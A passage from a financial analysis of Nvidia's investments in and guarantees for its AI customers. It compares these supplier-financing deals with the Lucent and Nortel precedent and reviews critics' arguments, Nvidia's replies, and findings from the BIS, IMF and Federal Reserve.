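| CoreWeave | Shares; a promise to rent unsold capacity | $2 billion in January 2026, plus older shares; $6.3 billion | No total published, but all its GPUs are Nvidia's | At closing; when capacity is unsold | Lenders, customers who pay in advance | About $9 billion |
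| Reflection AI | Shares | $800 million | Up to $7.3 billion of rented Nvidia systems | In funding rounds | Other investors | $800 million |

The maximums add up to about $167 billion, or roughly two and a half quarters of Nvidia's profit at the latest rate. OpenAI accounts for four fifths of that, mostly because of the Ohio guarantee. Actual losses would almost certainly be smaller, since the guarantee shrinks over 20 years and Nvidia could look for another tenant. The total leaves out Nvidia's older Thinking Machines shares, whose value isn't public.

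The most important difference is whether a customer's failure could require Nvidia to pay more, as it could with OpenAI and CoreWeave but not with Reflection. The Ohio guarantee is the only support in the table with a published requirement to use Nvidia's systems.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, classify such relationships by which way goods and money flow. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) defines a relationship as circular if one AI firm invests in another and either firm sells to the other within the same five years. In the most common kind, the investor is also the supplier, as Nvidia is to the four AI labs. Nvidia both sells to CoreWeave and buys cloud services from it, so it supports CoreWeave's revenue as well as its share capital.

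### The critics' case

When Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, in autumn 2025, Fortune wrote about a small group of sceptics who worried that it was financing its own customers to keep sales high. The best known are Michael Burry and Jim Chanos, investors who bet on falling share prices. Burry bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, and Chanos foresaw the collapse of the energy company Enron. Both questioned Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave, according to *Nvidia says it isn't using 'circular financing' schemes*. A year later the Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar called Nvidia's supplier financing a "Jenga tower" in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026).

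The critics' first point is that a chip order gives investors weaker evidence of the chips' value if Nvidia supplied part of the money. Normally, an order for $1 billion of chips means that someone outside Nvidia thinks they are worth $1 billion. Chanos and Burry add that some of the buyers lose money (*Nvidia hits back at short seller as leaked memo goes public*), so those buyers can keep ordering only as long as investors keep funding them.

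Nvidia's investments can also attract money from others. In the rental example earlier, a $5 billion round for Thinking Machines led to about $12.7 billion of Nvidia sales in the first year, about five times Nvidia's investment. The Ohio guarantee could support up to $170 billion of sales without an upfront payment from Nvidia. Comparing Nvidia's investments with its revenue therefore understates how much of that revenue depends on its support.

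Second, if AI demand fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips at the same time as its shares in the buyers lost value. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes the same mechanism. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) says that trouble at the companies that receive the investment would lower revenue forecasts and the value of the investments, and so weaken the debt in these deals. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that Wu has warned of a "triple whammy".

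If Nvidia's sales ran 40% below their October rate for a year, it would lose about $139 billion of gross profit at its latest gross margin. If its $109.7 billion of investments also lost half their value, it would lose about another $55 billion. The Ohio guarantee would add little at first, because the first phase of the campus won't be ready until 2028. The losses would come together, as the critics say, but the missing sales would cost Nvidia two and a half times as much as the investments, and it would probably lose most of those sales even if it had never bought a share in a customer.

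Nvidia's guarantees also depend on its own credit, which a glut would weaken. On 25 November 2026 the rating agency S&P warned that it would very probably lower Nvidia's AA rating because of governance risks after Jensen Huang's departure and return as chief executive. It expected to lower the rating by only one step, unless investigations or new revelations hurt Nvidia's reputation or business (trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026)). A one-step cut would hardly worry a landlord in Ohio, but a long slump in chip sales might, because tenants would be most likely to default during such a slump.

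### Lucent and Nortel

Critics most often cite the precedent of Lucent, an American maker of telephone and internet equipment. In the late 1990s, dozens of new phone companies were building networks before they had many customers. Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment, as did its Canadian rival, Nortel.

By September 2000 Lucent had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and loan guarantees, about 24% of its revenue that year. Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion, or 10% of its revenue, and customers had drawn about $1.4 billion of the promised money. Then investors stopped funding the new phone companies. Many went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost the customers and much of the money they had lent.

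Over its next two financial years, Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts, including those on customer loans. Its net losses in those years were $28 billion, about eight times as much. Revenue from the businesses it kept fell from $28.9 billion to $12.3 billion. Nortel lost $27.3 billion in 2001, largely because it wrote down companies it had bought at boom prices, and its revenue fell from about $30 billion to $17.5 billion. At both companies, the collapse in orders did much more damage than the bad loans, as in the Nvidia example above.

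Lucent's dealings with Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices, are the clearest case of a supplier's money creating false demand. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, and ordered Lucent to return $188 million for the benefit of Winstar's creditors. An appeals court upheld the order. There is no known evidence that Nvidia has pressed customers to buy early, and it would have little reason to during a shortage.

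Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers rather than lending to them. A loan has a repayment date, so it can push a struggling customer into bankruptcy, which shares can't do. But in a bankruptcy, lenders are paid before shareholders and usually recover something.

Suppose a supplier puts $1 billion into each of ten customers and seven of them fail. If it made loans, recovers 30% of each failed loan, and is repaid in full with a total of 30% interest by the other three, it gets back $6 billion of its $10 billion. If it bought shares, it gets nothing from the seven, but it breaks even if its shares in the other three rise to about 3.3 times what it paid. Nvidia's gains on shares in successful customers could therefore cover its losses on the others, which the interest on Lucent's loans could never have done. Nvidia's OpenAI shares have already gained a good deal on paper.

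That defence doesn't apply to Nvidia's guarantees, which are more like Lucent's loans and are larger relative to revenue. The figures for Nvidia below combine its $118 billion of guarantees with its $32 billion of commitments to AI cloud companies.

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised support | $8.1 billion | $150 billion |
| Share of annual revenue | 24% | 38% |
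| Time needed to earn it at the latest rate of profit | Nearly seven years | About seven months |
| Main form | Loans | Guarantees |

Nvidia is far safer than Lucent was because it is much more profitable and its largest guarantee runs for decades. A slump would reduce its profit, but these promises would threaten Nvidia only if it became a much weaker company.

Nvidia's customers also differ from Lucent's. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, in its latest financial stability report, expects the pace of data-centre investment to pass that of the 1990s telecoms boom soon. But the largest cloud companies have strong cash flows and, at least until this year, needed less debt to pay for the investment. Hyperscalers like these bought 56% of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, whereas many of Lucent's borrowers had little income beyond what investors gave them.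 Much of the fibre from the telecoms boom lay unused for years, while CoreWeave had almost nothing left to rent in August 2026.

Thinking Machines and Reflection look more like the phone companies, because they have promised to use a lot of equipment before they have the revenue to pay for it.

### Nvidia's replies

In November 2025 Nvidia sent stock analysts a seven-page memo that answered claims by Burry and other critics point by point, including those in a Substack article, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025). Nvidia rejected a widely repeated $610 billion figure for circular financing. It wrote that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their capital from others (The American Bazaar). It denied relying on supplier financing, since customers paid for chips in about 53 days, whereas suppliers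 that lend to customers may wait years for payment.

Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported that Burry stood by his analysis. He also wrote that he wasn't calling Nvidia another Enron. He has compared it with Cisco, a real and profitable business whose customers bought too much network equipment before 2001.

The memo's figures supported Nvidia's case at the time. Most of them no longer do.

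| | Memo, November 2025 | Latest figure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in the first nine months of the financial year | $4.7 billion | $58.1 billion |
| As a share of revenue | About 3% | About 20% |
| Average time customers take to pay | 53 days | About 60 days |
| Guarantees | One, of insignificant value | Up to $118 billion |

The two investment figures may not cover exactly the same items, but a difference in definition is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise. Investments equal to a fifth of revenue are no longer small, but at least four fifths of Nvidia's sales can't have been paid for directly with money from its share purchases.

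The reply about outside money has held up better. Nvidia supplied less than half of the money in each completed round.

| Fundraising | Total | Nvidia's part | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, reported in autumn 2026 | $5 billion | About $2.5 billion | 50% |
| Reflection AI, October 2025 | $2 billion | Up to $800 million | Up to 40% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | Up to $10 billion | Up to 33% |
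| OpenAI, spring 2026 | $122 billion | $30 billion | 25% |
| CoreWeave's planned capital spending, 2026 | $37–39 billion | $2 billion | About 5% |

However, some of the outside investors are also suppliers. Amazon, which rents computing to OpenAI, put $50 billion into OpenAI's round. Amazon and Nvidia together provided about two thirds of the money, so at most a third came from investors with nothing to sell to OpenAI. Other suppliers bought shares alongside Nvidia in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing.

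Revenue from end users is a harder test, because investors' money eventually runs out unless customers' payments replace it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic's was about $69 billion in the third quarter. Their combined revenue of about $119 billion is only 28% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its October rate, and the labs also have to pay staff and buy other companies' chips. Each has promised to spend about 13 times its annual revenue on computing over several years.

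This comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia. Hyperscalers also use its chips for advertising, search and customers other than the labs, and that revenue doesn't appear in the labs' figures. A data centre also earns its revenue over several years after Nvidia records the sale. Still, a good part of the hyperscalers' orders depends on the labs renting computing capacity from them, so those orders aren't wholly independent evidence of demand.

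Nvidia's best reply to the charge that demand is circular is that its systems are in short supply. If it can't make enough of them to meet its customers' forecasts, as Kress told analysts in August 2026, its support mainly affects which customers get the chips. But those forecasts come partly from labs and cloud companies that rely on investors' money. A shortage shows that customers want the chips at today's price and can get funding, but not whether they will earn enough to keep buying.

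Much of the demand for Nvidia's chips comes from companies that spend far more than they earn, and Nvidia provides a growing share of the money they spend. This is a weaker claim than the charge that Nvidia funds most of its own sales, which is wrong, but it is more worrying.

### What central banks and researchers have found

Estimates of the size of circular financing vary because they count different things. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies received about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The $1.4 trillion often cited in headlines is what the customers promised to buy. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, counted the financing in November when she put the total at just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt (EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop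 Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026)).

By the IMF's figures, total financing came to about 68% of customers' promised purchases. Shares alone came to 21%, compared with about 15% for Nvidia's deal with OpenAI and 6% for Thinking Machines.

Frost and colleagues studied 1,246 AI firms and found 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. Circular deals, in which the two firms also traded with each other, made up 16.1% of AI-to-AI deals by number and 46.4% by value, so the average circular deal was about four and a half times as large as the average for other deals. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in.

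The 46.4% figure overstates how much of the money came from trading partners. If any AI investor in a round also trades with the company, Frost and colleagues count the whole round, because they can't see how much each investor paid. The full $5 billion for Thinking Machines would count as circular if Nvidia took part, even if it paid only $1 million. The method also counts firms that traded with a company in one year and invested in it in another, whether or not the trade and the investment were connected.

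Frost and colleagues also give a good economic reason for these deals. A supplier sees how much a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, so it can judge the risk better than an outside lender. That could explain Nvidia's early confidence in CoreWeave. The argument is less persuasive for Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker on Google's cloud and hasn't yet installed any of the gigawatt of capacity it agreed on with Nvidia.

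American officials worry most about promises that don't count as debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve's estimate that seven companies, including Nvidia, have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees of assets' future value. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve notes that chip designers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that a customer uses as loan collateral, and often buy shares in the same customer. A fall in AI demand could therefore hurt chip designers much more than their recorded debts suggest.

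*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the $3 trillion total from the companies' filings and found that only about 4% of it, or $120 billion, is guarantees for other companies. Most of the rest is the companies' own leases and orders. But the Ohio guarantee alone is up to $105 billion, so if the newsletter counted it in full, Nvidia gave nearly all of these guarantees by value. A satisfactory credit rating would end the Ohio guarantee (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest*), so Nvidia would still be bound by it if OpenAI became riskier.

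Several authorities complain that outsiders can't see the terms. The BIS wrote in its June 2026 annual report that companies usually disclose little about such deals and might pledge the same asset more than once (PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable*). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that complex financing makes it harder for investors to know who would bear the losses (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). Nikolas Speer of the German regulator BaFin told banks that links between AI companies were "hard to see into from the outside" (PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*). Secrecy matters even if most of the deals are sound, because frightened investors who can't tell good borrowers from bad ones may sell their investments in both.

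Authorities and financial firms have also become more worried. In January 2026 BIS economists called the risks to financial stability moderate, as long as AI companies met high expectations for their earnings (*Financing the AI boom* (2026)). By June the BIS was warning that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). The statements are compatible, because the January one is about how great the risk looked at the time and the June one is about how bad a bust could be. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 financial firms and advisers, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

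### Whether Nvidia's money keeps out rival chips

Critics of Nvidia's market power worry instead that customers who take its money will be less willing to buy from AMD or use Google's chips. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* concludes that Nvidia's established position and the high cost of switching already make it hard for rivals to challenge the company. An investment could add to that advantage by tying payments to Nvidia's systems, or by paying engineers to adapt a lab's software to them. In a shortage, a lab might also fear losing its place in Nvidia's queue if it made a large order from AMD.

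The behavior of the two largest labs gives little support to this theory, since both made large commitments to rival chips after Nvidia had promised them money. These labs are so important to chipmakers that they can take money from several and still bargain over price.

Smaller companies have less choice. Thinking Machines relies on Nvidia's chips, possibly because Nvidia invested in it or because its small engineering team prefers to work with one kind of chip. Its contract with Google is also for Nvidia systems, although Google offers its own chips too, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

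The Ohio guarantee is the best evidence for the concern because it reserves nearly the whole campus for Nvidia. A rival with a cheaper chip would still have to persuade OpenAI to build somewhere else, or to give up a guarantee that makes the site much easier to finance. Few competitors could offer a similar guarantee, since AMD earns only a small fraction of Nvidia's profit.

Supplier financing can also help challengers, such as AMD with its warrants for OpenAI and Broadcom with its notes for Anthropic. Competition authorities would therefore do better to examine exclusive terms than to object to every supplier that buys shares in a customer.

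### What Thinking Machines adds

A $2.5 billion investment in Thinking Machines would make up about 1.5% of the most Nvidia could lose on the five customers, and it equals less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October. If this were Nvidia's only deal with a customer, it would give no reason to question whether Nvidia's sales were real.

The deal does worse on the other tests. Nvidia would supply half of the round, the largest share of any fundraising in the comparison, although Accel's participation gives some assurance about the price. Thinking Machines also has very little revenue relative to the computing it plans to use. Renting the whole gigawatt for five years would cost more than 180 times its annualised revenue of $300 million, compared with about 13 times for the commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of that gap exists because Thinking Machines began selling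 its first product only a year ago, and a company that young should have plans far larger than its sales. The gigawatt also seems to be more a target than a firm order, so Thinking Machines can probably take less.

For Nvidia, the order is worth much more than the shares. At its latest profit margin, it would earn about $22 billion on $40 billion of equipment for the full gigawatt, nine times what it would invest. If Thinking Machines ran out of money after installing a quarter of the systems, Nvidia would lose its $2.5 billion investment but, in today's market, would sell the remaining systems to somebody else. In a glut, it would also lose about $17 billion of expected profit on those systems, and probably orders from many other customers.

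With a rent guarantee of the size considered earlier, Nvidia's maximum loss on Thinking Machines would rise to about $30 billion. That is more than it could lose on Anthropic, even though Thinking Machines has less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.
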